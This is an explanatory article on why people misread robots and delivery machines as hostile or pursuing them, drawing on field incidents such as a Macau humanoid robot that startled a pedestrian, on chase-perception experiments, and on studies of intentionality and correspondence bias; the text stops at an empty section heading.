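# When humans misread machine behaviour as hostile or predatory intent

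## What does it mean to misread a machine's intent?

People who meet a robot, driverless vehicle or software agent usually try to work out what it is doing, and sometimes they decide it means them harm. On 5 March 2026 an elderly woman stopped in a narrow lane in Macau to check her phone, turned, and found a humanoid robot behind her, as Macau Daily Times reported in *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*. She reportedly believed it was following her, according to Asianet Newsable, but the police said it had only paused and was waiting for her to move.

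The woman was a bystander, a person who meets a machine without having chosen to use it or received instructions about it. She formed a hostile reading, a belief that a machine means to harm, hunt, obstruct or spy on the person who meets it. Hostile readings can be true or false. Whether hers was a mistake depends on what the robot "really" intended, and there are at least three places to look for an answer.

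### Three things "intent" can refer to

The nearest thing to a machine's intent is the machine goal, the state that its software or operator is acting to bring about at a given moment, such as reaching the next corner or keeping a metre away from the person in front. The operator is the person who controls or supervises the machine at the time, on the spot or remotely. When an operator steers by hand, the machine goal is wherever the operator is steering, but the operator's purpose in going there, such as testing the machine or finishing a shift, is separate. The deployer is the person or organisation that put the machine where it is and benefits from it. The deployer's interest might be selling lunches or collecting data, and it can stay the same for years while the machine goal changes every second.

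One example is the sidewalk delivery robot. Serve Robotics, an American company, had more than 2,000 of them at the end of 2025, and its *Form 10-K*, an annual report to the US securities regulator, describes how they work. The robot drives itself to a restaurant, waits outside until the staff load the food, then drives to the customer. Its software identifies pavement surfaces, traffic signals, obstacles and pedestrians, and predicts where the moving ones will go next. So the robot's goal at any moment is small and local, such as getting past a bench or letting a person by.

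A remote supervisor, who may be overseeing several deliveries at once, watches by video link and helps at some crossings or when the robot cannot get through. The supervisor's commands usually don't conflict with the software, but if one would risk a collision, Serve's robot is designed to override it and stop.

Serve, which deploys the robots, earns money from deliveries and from selling advertising space on the outside of the robots. It is also trying to build a business in licensing software and data, including video and lidar (laser distance measurements), though it lists that licensing model among its risks and calls it unproven. The cameras have already been used for more than navigation. *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*, a 404 Media report based on internal emails, shows that Serve gave the Los Angeles police video from at least one robot as evidence in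 a criminal case. Two people had tried to steal a robot, and Serve shared the footage both on its own initiative and after a subpoena, according to Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA*. There is little sinister about a company pursuing thieves, but the police would also have received footage of anyone who walked through the shot.

Now suppose the robot stops a metre in front of a pedestrian. It may have made a fail-safe stop, a programmed halt that a machine makes when it senses a person close by or cannot resolve a situation. It may be waiting for the supervisor's help with the crossing ahead, or it may have arrived at the restaurant next door. It may also have lost power and been stopped by a mechanical brake, in which case no goal explains the stop. These stops look much alike from the pavement. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth,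 2026), a video study of cleaning robots at a large European airport, calls this difficulty "the halting problem", a name it shares with an unrelated theorem in computer science. When a self-driving car or a robot stops, people nearby cannot tell why, or whether it is giving way to them. Sometimes it starts again just as they do, and nobody knows who should go first.

### What counts as a misreading

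A bystander misreads a machine when what they infer doesn't match whichever of the three (machine goal, operator's purpose, deployer's interest) explains its behaviour. The main difficulty is deciding which one explains it, and a rough test is to ask what would have to change for the machine to act differently. If the robot made a fail-safe stop, it would have kept rolling had the pedestrian not been there, and it would have stopped even if Serve had no plans to license video. A pedestrian who thinks "it stopped in order to film me" has therefore misread the stop. The same pedestrian could also think "this company may keep pictures of me and use them", which is not a misreading, because the deployer's interest helps explain what happens to the recording.

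A similar distinction applies to the Macau case. The robot belonged to an education centre that was using it to engage residents and tourists. The centre's head told reporters that it was partly programmed and partly remote-controlled, so either the software or the man operating it could have made it stop. If the police account is right, it was false that the robot was stalking anyone, but roughly right that somebody had sent it out to get people's attention.

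Bystanders can misread a machine's intent in two ways. In a false alarm, a person sees hostility when neither the machine's goal nor the people behind it are hostile. In a missed threat, a person takes a machine for harmless when it serves a purpose hostile to them. Psychologists have described two biases that make false alarms more likely. Intentionality bias is the tendency to explain ambiguous behaviour as deliberate rather than accidental, and hostile attribution bias is the tendency to explain ambiguous harm as hostile in intent.

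These habits may be less foolish than they sound, because the two errors rarely cost the same. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the arithmetic for someone who hears a noise that might be a lion. Let *R* be the cost of running away, *D* the cost of staying put if the lion is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. If running gives complete protection, it pays whenever

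*p* > *R* / *D*

If running uses 100 calories and being attacked does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, running makes sense once the chance of an attack reaches one in a hundred. Someone who runs at exactly that level of risk is following a sound policy, even though there will be no attack 99 times out of 100. A false alarm can therefore be a misreading and still be a reasonable bet.

The same inequality can also count against alarm, because it justifies small responses to serious dangers much more readily than it justifies a fight. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 robots that turn up behind a person in the street is there to do harm. A reaction then makes sense only if the harm would be more than 10,000 times as bad as the reaction. Glancing back or stepping aside probably meets that test, but running into traffic or kicking the machine over probably doesn't. Part of the harm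 from the kick also falls on somebody else, which Nesse's calculation leaves out.

Missed threats are harder to study than false alarms. Someone who misses a threat walks on, without the shouting, video or call to the police that a false alarm can produce. Any collection of reported incidents will therefore probably overrepresent false alarms.

### Goals without minds

A robot's intent can be misread even if the robot has no mind, because the definition requires only goals. Software can have a goal in the thin sense that it selects actions that tend to bring about some state. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system of this kind, which pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and the conditions of its use. This description is also useful because it includes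 the operator and the deployer.

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one works from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is hopeless in practice unless the machine is broken or unplugged. From the design stance, one works from the program and assumes that every part functions as designed. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, and works out the most rational move. Dennett argued that this stance works on good chess computers when the others are unmanageable, and that using it does not commit anyone to the view that the computer really has beliefs. He wrote that the decision to use it is "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong".

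People seem to take this stance towards robots readily. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) gave 90 university students pictures and short descriptions of eight kitchen behaviours, such as mopping the floor or breaking a glass. The behaviours were performed by a person in 47 of the questionnaires and by a humanoid robot in the other 43. The two groups gave similar ratings of how intentional and controllable the behaviours were, but differed over how well goals and dispositions explained them. This is modest evidence, because looking at staged still pictures is different from meeting a moving machine in the street. Thellman and colleagues also point out that taking the stance is different from believing that a robot has a mind. Someone watching a Donald Duck film understands that Donald is angry with the chipmunks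 without supposing that Donald exists. Similarly, a person can jump back from a robot without holding any theory of machine consciousness.

Dennett's chess player knows the computer's goal from the rules of chess and has to work out its move. A bystander who sees a robot on the street has to rely on goal inference, which means working out what an agent is trying to do from what it has done so far. This is often harder, because many goals can fit the same few steps. A robot walking behind someone may be following them or going to the same tram stop.

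The intentional stance also fails when a machine malfunctions, because its predictions depend on the machine being well designed and working properly. Dennett noted that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. He also observed that when an intentional prediction fails, people first revise their idea of what the agent knows or wants, and only later question whether it is behaving rationally. If that habit extends to robots, a bystander who sees one lurch will look for a new goal that explains the movement before considering a loose joint.

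### What a bystander has to go on

People who use a delivery robot are less likely to misread its intent, because they know what it is for before it arrives and have agreed to deal with it. When a Serve robot reaches a restaurant, it notifies the staff, often through a tablet they already use for deliveries, and the customer later unlocks the lid with an app. Pedestrians along its route receive no message and haven't agreed to deal with it.

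This difference affects what counts as good behaviour by the machine. Predictability is how well behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and a customer waiting for noodles knows the goal. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the correct goal from behaviour still under way, which is what the pedestrian needs. A robot can be predictable but not very legible. If it cuts straight across a square to the customer's door, it does what the customer expects, but a stranger standing near the door sees a machine coming at them. Designers can add an external signal (a light, display, sound or message that tells people outside the machine what it is doing), but a bystander still has to notice and understand it.

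Bystanders also have very little time to judge a robot. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) calls them "incidentally copresent persons" and notes that they typically form their impressions in brief, unplanned encounters. In the airport that Brown and colleagues filmed, travellers met a given robot once and had to rely on general expectations about how things move. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of an urban robot, reports that for much of the deployment most passers-by walked past without noticing it. Someone who looks up from a phone to see a robot nearby has missed its approach, which might have shown where it was heading.

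Much of the evidence about a machine's intent is hidden from observers. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) reports a survey of 9,341 people in six countries that asked, among other things, whether a person was remotely controlling the robot in a video. Participants who saw the videos without explanatory text answered correctly 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. They did better when there was a remote operator (64.7%) than when there was none (44.6%). A bystander on the street has less time to judge than someone watching a video, but may be able to spot a person holding a controller. It is hard to know whose goal to infer without knowing who or what is controlling the robot.

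Researchers have given bystanders less attention than these handicaps might warrant. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023), a review of 77 papers, counts 172 kinds of information about intent that robots conveyed to people. Of these, 94 were for people supervising the robot and 23 were for bystanders.

None of this shows that people usually read machines as hostile. Zeng and colleagues asked 345 people in Germany and Japan to rate an autonomous cleaning robot on seven-point scales. Physical threat averaged 2.5 in Germany and 3.3 in Japan, both below the midpoint. Willingness to have such robots in one's city, which the field calls "existence acceptance", averaged 5.7 and 5.4. But the respondents were judging a single still picture, with a text that told them what the robot was and how big it was, and had not come across it unexpectedly.

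## Why does a moving machine look as if it is chasing or threatening someone?

The people in Germany and Japan who rated a cleaning robot as fairly unthreatening were looking at a still picture. Movement can change such an impression, even for shapes with no face, voice or limbs. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, published in 1944 by the Smith College psychologists Heider and Simmel, describes how people interpreted a film in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle. Viewers told a story about people. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a teaching page that compares the 1944 answers with those of a recent class, 97% called the big triangle a bully or something similar, and 75% called the disc frightened or timid. They agreed less about the small triangle, which 47% thought brave and 36% thought sly.

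In his 1983 autobiography, quoted in the magazine The Psychologist, Heider recalled imagining the small triangle and the disc in the film as lovers or friends, and the big triangle as a bully breaking in on them. The viewers had therefore understood what he intended, so their responses don't show that people see malice where there is none. The film does show that people can infer a character and a motive from a path alone. They can presumably do the same with a robot's path, which usually has no story behind it.

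Heider and Simmel also sorted the film's movements into four kinds, according to whether two shapes moved at the same time or one after the other, and whether they touched or stayed apart (Parovel, 2023, *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*). Viewers interpreted each combination according to which shape they took to be the cause. For instance, if two shapes cross a screen one behind the other, the rear one may seem to be chasing or the front one may seem to be leading. Someone who notices a robot behind them could likewise think that it is chasing them or that they are leading it, or could decide that neither is causing the other to move.

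### Looking alive and looking dangerous

A shape probably has to look alive before it can look hostile, and psychologists have a fairly good idea of what makes it look alive. The cues Parovel lists include starting to move without a push, changing speed or direction suddenly, and heading for a goal. A long shape also looks more alive if it points the way it is going, as most animals do. A delivery robot does all of these things when it pulls away from a kerb, slows for a bench and swings round a bin. Speed may add to the effect. In one experiment Parovel describes, objects moving steadily in a straight line looked more alive when they went faster, even when the difference in speed was an illusion.

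Something can look alive without looking dangerous, though. Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022), in *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, review experiments on newly hatched chicks, which prefer objects that set themselves in motion or change speed. The chicks move towards these objects because in nature one might well be their mother. To look like a threat, an object has to move in a particular way relative to someone else. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte held that once two objects are near enough to each other, people see one approach the other rather than just the distance between them shrinking, and that the approach can look friendly or aggressive.

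### How people detect a chase

Psychologists have studied chasing more than any other relation. In experiments published in 2009, Gao, Newman and Scholl showed people a screen with several moving discs. On some trials, all the discs wandered at random. On others, one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", while the rest wandered. Viewers had to say whether there was a wolf and, if so, which disc it was. They did this best when the wolf moved straight towards the sheep at every moment, a pattern researchers call "heat-seeking".

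The experimenters then let the wolf stray from the direct line, and they called the largest angle by which it could stray the "chasing subtlety". With a subtlety of 30°, the wolf could head anywhere up to 30° to either side of the sheep. Above that value viewers could no longer detect the chase, Parovel reports, although there was still plenty of chasing to detect. A little trigonometry shows how much. A wolf that moves at speed *v*, at an angle *θ* from the direct line, closes in on the sheep's current position at a speed of

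*v* cos *θ*

A wolf that strays by the full 30° from a direct path to the sheep still uses about 87% of its speed to get closer (cos 30° ≈ 0.87), but viewers are close to losing track of it. They seem to have been looking for a nearly straight approach, not just steady progress towards the sheep.

In a later experiment, Gao and Scholl interrupted the chase. Pauses did not make the wolf harder to detect, however much of the time they took up, according to Lemaire and Vallortigara. But when the experimenters filled the same intervals with random movement, detection fell quickly. This matters for robots because they often pause. A fail-safe stop behind a person is only a pause, so it may not make a robot look less like a pursuer in the way that wandering off would.

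Real pursuers often do something cleverer than head straight for their target, so Ji, Ward and Green (2023) tested other kinds of chase in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*. Ten research assistants played a game in which one person steered a "sheep" and either a computer or a second person steered the "wolf" chasing it. 81 students then watched recordings of the games and tried to pick the wolf out of 20 numbered discs, with a 5% chance of guessing right. They identified the computer's wolf, which headed straight for the sheep, 46% of the time, but the human's wolf only 27% of the time, even though only the human wanted to catch the sheep.

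In a second experiment, 42 people watched wolves that followed one of three rules. The direct wolf headed for the sheep's current position, the intercepting wolf headed for a point on the sheep's expected path, and the mimicking wolf copied the sheep's movements, going left when the sheep went left. The last two switched to direct pursuit when they got close. Participants spotted the direct wolf most often, then the interceptor, then the mimic. In simulations, the wolves that people missed more often were better at catching the sheep. The direct wolf succeeded only 38% of the time, mostly because the sheep was 1.5 times as fast as the wolf and slipped past. The interceptor succeeded 85% of the time and the mimic more than 99%.

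Ji and colleagues suspect that people recognise a chase by the shrinking distance between pursuer and target. The mimic kept roughly its starting distance from the sheep until a wall blocked one of them. A decoy in the same displays gives this idea some support, since it suggests that moving in step with someone is not enough to look like a pursuer. The decoy chased an invisible mirror image of the sheep, so its movements were as closely tied to the sheep's as the real wolf's were, but it was usually far from the sheep. When participants picked the wrong disc, they chose the decoy only 0.55% of the time, much less often than chance would predict.

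In another of their experiments, the sheep was invisible and everything else stayed the same. The 45 participants did no better than chance at finding the wolf. Each of the other discs was chasing its own invisible target, so the wolf's path didn't stand out unless viewers could see the sheep. A bystander with a robot behind them has an advantage over these viewers, because they know where the supposed target is. Someone across the road who can see the robot but not the person in front of it is in much the same position as the viewers.

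All of these participants knew that they were looking for a wolf, watched from above, and were not being chased themselves. The experiments measure how well people find an actual pursuer, so they are weaker evidence of how readily people see a pursuer when there is none.

### Darts that seem to hunt

Gao, McCarthy and Scholl came closer to that question in 2010, using shapes that were not chasing anything. *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2014) describes the experiments. In one, participants steered a green circle with a mouse and tried to escape from a white disc that was chasing it among six similar discs. Seven white darts shaped like arrowheads also drifted about the screen. The darts always pointed at the green circle on half the trials and at right angles to it on the other half. Participants escaped less often when the darts pointed at their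 circle, even though the experimenters had told them to ignore the darts.

Another version had no chaser. Darts wandered at random in four areas of the screen, and participants only had to avoid touching them. In two areas the darts pointed at the participant's green circle, and in the other two they pointed at right angles to it. People spent less time in the areas where the darts pointed at their circle. The same happened when the experimenters replaced the darts with discs that had two red dots for eyes. Participants spent 46.9% of their time in the areas where the discs faced them, compared with the 50% expected if the direction the discs faced made no difference. Gao and colleagues named this the "wolfpack effect" and took it to show that the direction something faces is a cue to its intentions, separate from where it goes.

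Šimkovic and Träuble thought that the darts might have seemed to move towards people after all. In the original experiments, each dart turned about the notch at its back, but people place the middle of a dart further forward, towards the nose. When a dart swings round its notch to point at somebody, the place they regard as its middle also swings towards them. They may then see a small lunge and move away from it, even if the direction the dart points has no effect on them.

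To test this idea, the experimenters repeated the avoidance task and then had students keep a green circle exactly halfway between two moving darts. In the halfway task, students left too much room on the side of the dart that was pointing at the circle, as if that dart's middle were 0.25° of visual angle in front of the notch (the whole dart was between 1° and 2° long). In the avoidance task, with the pivot at the notch, students spent 47.8% of the time in the areas where the darts faced them. This effect was real but small, about 0.4 seconds in a 17-second trial. It shrank when the experimenters moved the pivot towards the nose, and they estimated that it would disappear with the pivot 0.2° in front of the notch, give or take about 0.1°, which is roughly where students placed the middle in the halfway task.

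This explains the dart results well, but it has gaps. The estimate comes from fitting a straight line to results that were not quite linear, probably because the experimenters combined trials with different pivots. They also failed to reproduce the effect with the red-eyed discs. Those students spent 50.4% of their time in the areas where the discs faced them, so they showed no avoidance. Šimkovic and Träuble attribute the failure to a lack of motivation, because they added a beep at every collision only later, for the darts. That may be right, but their explanation of the dart results remains untested for the discs.

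Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016), in *Animacy & Action*, had people use a cursor to collect dots of "food". People did worse when darts turned to face the cursor, even though the darts were irrelevant to the task. This suggests that people can't easily ignore shapes that turn towards them, but the result alone doesn't show whether the turning or the apparent lunge bothers them.

For a robot on a pavement, the answer may not make much practical difference, because a long robot that turns to face someone often does get closer to them. Suppose a robot turns about its rear wheels, its nose is 60 centimetres in front of those wheels, and a person is standing two metres to the side of them. The turn brings the nose from about 2.1 metres away from the person to 1.4 metres. The person sees the front end come 70 centimetres closer, though the robot may only be lining itself up with a gap in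 the crowd.

### Posture and approach in real robots

Experiments with discs allow precise control, but people don't fear that a disc will hurt them. Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spot*, had 21 people in Delft walk past Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The robot either trotted on straight legs with its arm raised (the "dominant" version) or crawled on bent legs with its arm pulled in (the "submissive" version). Each participant met each version eight times head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide, and eight times at a crossing where the robot came from the side.

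Participants then rated how safe they had felt on a five-point scale, giving the submissive robot an average of 3.5 and the dominant one 3.2. Approach direction made the same difference, with averages of 3.5 for crossing and 3.2 for meeting head-on. Eleven of the 21 participants described the dominant robot in more negative terms, calling it intimidating, scary or, in one case, rude. One of them said the raised arm, which people took for a head, was level with their eyes.

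These differences are hard to attribute to any single cue. The corridor forced people close to the robot, so the lack of space, rather than the direction, may have caused the low ratings for head-on meetings. The two walking styles differed in gait as well as height, and one participant thought the crouching robot was slower and more careful. The robot's top speed was half a metre per second in both styles, well below a normal walking pace, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a fast approach. All the participants had already seen Spot, at least in pictures or videos, and knew it was coming, so they were not bystanders in the full sense.

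People's behaviour changed less than their feelings. Hashimoto and colleagues found no clear difference between the two styles in how close participants came to the robot or how long the two took to pass each other. At the crossing, people reached the middle first 81.5% of the time, and the robot's posture had no detectable effect on this. Mild unease may not be enough to make people take a detour, but a narrow corridor also leaves little room for one, and a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

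The researchers designed the robot's crouch, with its bent legs and lowered body, to look submissive, and it worked for most participants. But the crouch reminded one participant of a dog stalking something, and they felt that the robot might pounce. A designer who lowers a robot to make it less imposing can't be sure that a stranger won't think it is about to attack.

Participants who had already met Spot in person rated it as slightly less safe than those who knew it only from pictures and videos (3.3 against 3.5). Some participants said they had become less confident during the trials because the robot stumbled and reacted inconsistently, for instance by sometimes stopping for them and sometimes walking on.

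In *It Almost Wanted to Hurt Someone*, Turner, Vanderschantz and colleagues (2026) describe a robot they made unpleasant on purpose, partly through irregular movement. Spike was a dark blue column 93 centimetres tall, with a spiky top and an annoyed-looking face, that lurched, zigzagged and twitched. 104 people, mostly teenagers, watched it roam around a pen. One said the twitching was "almost like it wanted to hurt someone", and another called its movement jerky and almost aggressive. "Angry" was among the most common words people used for it (28 times), but they also used "cool" 16 times. The average score for disturbance was 3.4, below the midpoint of 4, and individual scores ran from 1 to 7. These mixed reactions suggest that even people who set out to build a frightening robot have no reliable way to do it. Because Spike had so many supposedly creepy features at once and there was no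 ordinary robot to compare it with, we can't tell how much of the reaction was due to its movement.

A robot's movements can also affect how people take its mistakes. *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, an IMPO article by the researchers, describes an experiment in which 50 people talked and made decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Sometimes Pepper gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. For some participants it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and for others it stayed motionless.

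The mistakes reduced trust whether the robot was animated or motionless. When it was animated, they were also followed by more activity in two regions at the front of the brain, one of which helps people work out what others intend. The two regions also became more closely coordinated, which did not happen with the motionless robot. This coordination predicted a rise in oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding. The more oxytocin rose, the less people trusted the robot and the less they took its advice. The researchers conclude that people treat an error as a breach of manners when the robot is animated and as a malfunction when it is motionless.

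This evidence about suspicion may not apply to encounters with machines on the street. All 50 participants were young men, the study used only one type of robot, and the sensor could not reach the deeper parts of the brain. The mistakes were conversational, and no robot followed or approached anyone. Being wary of bad advice is different from being afraid of an attack. The hormone result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that oxytocin caused the distrust.

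### What a missed attack costs

If people sometimes see a pursuer in a harmless machine, that may be because failing to see a real one was worse. Nesse's sum for the noise that might be a lion counts the cost of running whether or not the lion is there. A slightly different version counts only mistakes. Suppose that a needless alarm costs 1, a missed attack costs 100 and a correct judgement costs nothing. If the probability of an attack is *p*, raising the alarm costs 1 − *p* on average and staying calm costs 100*p*. The alarm is the better choice when

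100*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/101

which is about 1%. If a missed attack costs only 10, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. If it costs 1,000, it falls to about 0.1%.

A sign of pursuit has to be strong evidence to justify alarm. Suppose again that one in 10,000 robots that turn up behind a person is there to do harm, so the odds are 1 to 9,999, and that a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Alarm is then justified once the odds reach 1 to 100, so the sign has to be about a hundred times as common among harmful robots as among harmless ones. A stranger taking every turning that a person takes might be evidence that strong, but a robot coming straight towards them isn't, because harmless robots do that all day.

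However, a person who has never met a robot doesn't know how many robots are harmful or how harmless ones usually move, and may fall back on what they know about people and animals. If so, false alarms should become rarer as people get used to robots, though the low ratings from those who had met Spot before are a reason for caution.

The argument describes what a good alarm would do but doesn't show that people have one. Parovel favours the view that vision includes a fast, automatic detector of living things, which evolved because it helped our ancestors survive. But that detector need not be an alarm, because finding prey, a mate or a parent also helps an animal survive, and the chicks were looking for company. The chasing experiments don't reveal a bias towards alarm either. Ji and colleagues made their viewers name one disc on every trial, so nobody could report more than one wolf, and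 a wrong answer had no consequences. The calculation makes frequent false alarms unsurprising, but it can't show that any particular one came from an evolved bias.

### Harmless behaviour that looks like pursuit

Several things that robots do for ordinary reasons resemble the cues in these experiments. The most common is facing the way they are going. Many wheeled robots can't move sideways, so they point at whatever lies ahead of them, including people they are going to pass. If a robot is going to pass a standing person with a metre to spare, its heading is less than 6° away from a direct line to that person when it is ten metres away, and stays within 30° until the two are only two metres apart. For most of its approach, it therefore looks much like a robot that is coming for them. The 30° limit comes from experiments with discs on a screen and may not carry over exactly to a street, though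 the geometry is the same.

Queueing is worse, because the robot doesn't go past. Suppose a robot is travelling at a metre per second, four metres behind a walker, and its software keeps it at least a metre from people. If the walker stops to look at a phone, the robot comes straight towards them for three seconds and halts right behind them. The walker gets both of the strongest cues from the disc experiments, a direct heading and a shrinking distance, although the robot has only failed to find room to overtake. In the police account of the woman in Macau, the robot similarly paused and waited for her to move.

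A robot that matches someone's pace can seem to be following them even if it stays five metres back. Viewers often overlooked the mimicking wolf, which suggests that matching pace should be less alarming, but they were watching from outside. A person in the street who thinks a robot is following them can slow down to let it pass. If the pavement is narrow, the robot slows down too, and it stops and starts when they do. Lemaire and Vallortigara describe experiments in which this kind of timing was important for seeing two moving shapes as interacting at all. The robot's software is only keeping a safe distance, but its response seems to confirm the person's suspicion. Pauses don't remove that impression, because a chase with pauses in it still looks like a chase.

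A person approached from behind misses most of these cues, including the direct heading and the shrinking distance, but may feel no less threatened. Neither the Delft study nor the disc experiments tested this, so it is a guess from related findings. When the person turns round, they see a machine that is close, points at them and isn't moving. Hashimoto and colleagues summarise a study by Xu and colleagues of how much room people like to have around a four-legged robot. Participants wanted more distance when the robot was standing still. They found it harder to tell what it was going to do and worried that it might move suddenly. Someone who turns round to find a robot a metre away has had no chance to keep that distance.

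## When does a fault or an accident look deliberate?

When a robot rolls over someone's foot, the person wants to know why. Its sensors may have missed the foot, or it may have swerved to avoid a pram. A humanoid might have been losing its balance. The robot's software may tolerate light contact in a crowd, or an operator may have steered it over the foot on purpose. The foot hurts just as much in each case, and the person usually can't check which explanation is right.

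Two biases can affect their answer. Intentionality bias may lead them to conclude that the robot meant to do it. Correspondence bias is the tendency to attribute behaviour to the character or attitudes of whoever did it, even when outside causes explain it. It could lead them to call the robot aggressive although they know that somebody else was steering.

People can think an act was deliberate without thinking it was hostile. Someone might believe that a robot pushed past them on purpose because it was late with a delivery. Concluding that it wanted to hurt them is a further step, which hostile attribution bias makes more likely.

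### Mishaps "on purpose"

Researchers can measure intentionality bias by showing people short sentences, such as "He broke the window", and asking whether he did it on purpose or by accident. The psychologist Rosset, who used this method in 2008, argued that people at first take every act to be deliberate, and call it an accident only when they know something that overrules this impression, such as that people slip on ice and forget things. If Rosset is right, people in a hurry should see more acts as deliberate, because overruling the first impression takes effort. People might also be more likely to see a robot's accidents as deliberate, since most know much less about how robots go wrong than about how people do.

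In a doctoral dissertation, *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots*, Zerka (2023) tried the method on robots. Each of 206 Polish internet users saw a picture of either a man called Robert, a humanoid robot or a mechanical robot, then read 22 sentences about what he or it had done. Nine described mishaps that people usually consider accidental, such as burning a meal, breaking a window or waking a baby. Half the participants had only 2.4 seconds for each answer.

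Participants called these mishaps deliberate 25% of the time without the time limit and 36% of the time with it. They did so more often for either robot than for Robert, with no clear difference between the two robots.

The effect of hurrying may be less interesting than it looks, because people who run out of time also guess. Suppose that a fraction *g* of the hurried answers were coin tosses, and that the rest were what people would have said with time to think. If a share *s* of unhurried answers are "on purpose", the share among hurried answers should be

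(1 − *g*)*s* + *g*/2

With *g* at 40%, the figure for the mishaps rises from 25% to 35%, almost exactly what Zerka found. The figure for obvious accidents, such as falling down the stairs, should rise from 9% to 25%, and it rose to 22%. For obviously deliberate acts, such as typing an email, it should fall from 86% to 71%, and it fell to 68%. The fit is worse for acts that are usually deliberate but can be accidental, such as deleting an email, where the figure should fall from 69% to 61% but fell to 52%. So guessing could explain much, but probably not all, of the time-pressure effect. Guessing explains the difference between the robots and Robert less naturally, unless people also guess more when they have to say whether a robot was late on purpose.

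A more important limit, for hostile readings, is that the experiment left out two acts that looked like attacks. Zerka had first tested a longer list of sentences on 164 other people, who saw no pictures and had no time limit. Of those who read that Robert had kicked a dog, 55% thought he did it on purpose, compared with 19% of those who read the same about a robot. For setting a house on fire, the figures were 42% and 21%. Zerka dropped both sentences because too many people thought Robert had acted deliberately for them to count as likely accidents. The finding that people are readier to see intent in a robot's mishaps therefore comes from events like burnt meals and broken windows. For the two acts that looked like attacks, people were less likely to see intent in the robot than in Robert.

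The same pattern appeared for some milder unfriendly acts. In the preliminary test, 57% thought Robert had ignored a question on purpose, compared with 26% for the robot, and 40% thought he had deliberately cut off another driver, compared with 24% for the robot. But in the main experiment, which added pictures, Zerka found no clear overall difference between Robert and the robots for a group of acts that included ignoring a question.

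Zerka explains the mishaps by saying that people expect machines not to make mistakes, so they assume that a robot that burns the dinner was programmed to. On this account, "on purpose" means something closer to "by design" and doesn't imply that the robot had a motive. A person who thinks that about the robot on their foot is making a claim about the people who built or deployed it. That claim could be true, for instance if the deployer had decided that faster deliveries justified a few bruised feet.

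A second experiment gives this explanation a little support. Some of its 272 participants first watched a 23-second video of a different robot carving wood or walking and waving. They called 26% of the mishaps deliberate, compared with 33% among people who saw no video. Zerka suggests that watching real robots at work weakens the impression that they never err. However, the video always showed the opposite type of robot from the one in the picture, so the contrast between the two may have affected their answers. Some of the people who saw no video also came from the earlier experiment.

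Thellman and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern when they showed students pictures of kitchen mishaps. On a seven-point scale, students rated a conscious goal as a more plausible cause of a burnt cake when a robot had burnt it (2.3) than when a person had (1.4). For a broken glass, the ratings were 2.5 and 1.6. All four ratings are far below the midpoint of 4, so the typical student still didn't think the robot or the person had caused the mishap on purpose. The paper contradicts itself about the direct ratings of intention. Students rated the robot's mishaps as less intentional than the person's according to the results section, but as more intentional according to the discussion. The ratings of goals fit the discussion better.

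### What a robot "really" thinks

A robot's operator or program often gives it no choice in what it does. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, tested whether people allow for this. They showed 231 American adults a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana, given by either a graduate assistant or the humanoid robot Pepper. They told some participants that the speaker had chosen the position, and others that somebody had assigned it. Participants then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

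The speech affected participants' ratings of the speaker's beliefs about as much when the position was assigned as when the speaker had chosen it, although an assigned speech should be weak evidence of what the speaker believes. Participants drew stronger conclusions about the robot than about the human. On average, they rated the human speaker's belief at 5.5 after a speech in favour and 3.9 after a speech against, and the robot's at 5.8 and 2.6, a gap about twice as large. They were also more confident about the robot's real opinion than about the person's.

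Edwards and Edwards are reluctant to call this an error, even though a robot that recites a script presumably has no opinion on marijuana. Inferring a person's belief from a speech that argues for an assigned position is risky because the person may privately disagree with it. A robot has no private view that could differ from its speech. If its "attitude" just means what it is set up to say, then the speech is excellent evidence of its attitude, and people were right to be more confident. They may have been thinking about the program, but the researchers didn't ask participants what they took a robot's belief to be, so the experiment can't distinguish this interpretation from a real bias.

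Students in the study by Thellman and colleagues thought a disposition was a less plausible cause of the burnt cake for the robot (2.5) than for the person (3.4), which counts against the idea that people attribute more character to robots. The wording may explain the difference. The Swedish term for "disposition" can also mean "personality trait", and someone could deny that a robot has a personality while being quite sure what it favours or opposes.

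Knowing about the assignment did, however, improve participants' impression of the robot that argued against legalisation, the unpopular position. They rated it 4.7 out of 7 when they knew it had no choice, and 3.9 when it had supposedly chosen. There was no such difference for the human speaker. Suppose a delivery robot blocks a wheelchair ramp because it has lost contact with its supervisor. If these results carry over, telling people the reason may make them dislike the robot less, even if they still describe it as obstructive. But the robot in the experiment gave a speech about drug policy and did not obstruct anyone, so the results may not apply to a blocked ramp.

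### Cheating and breaking down

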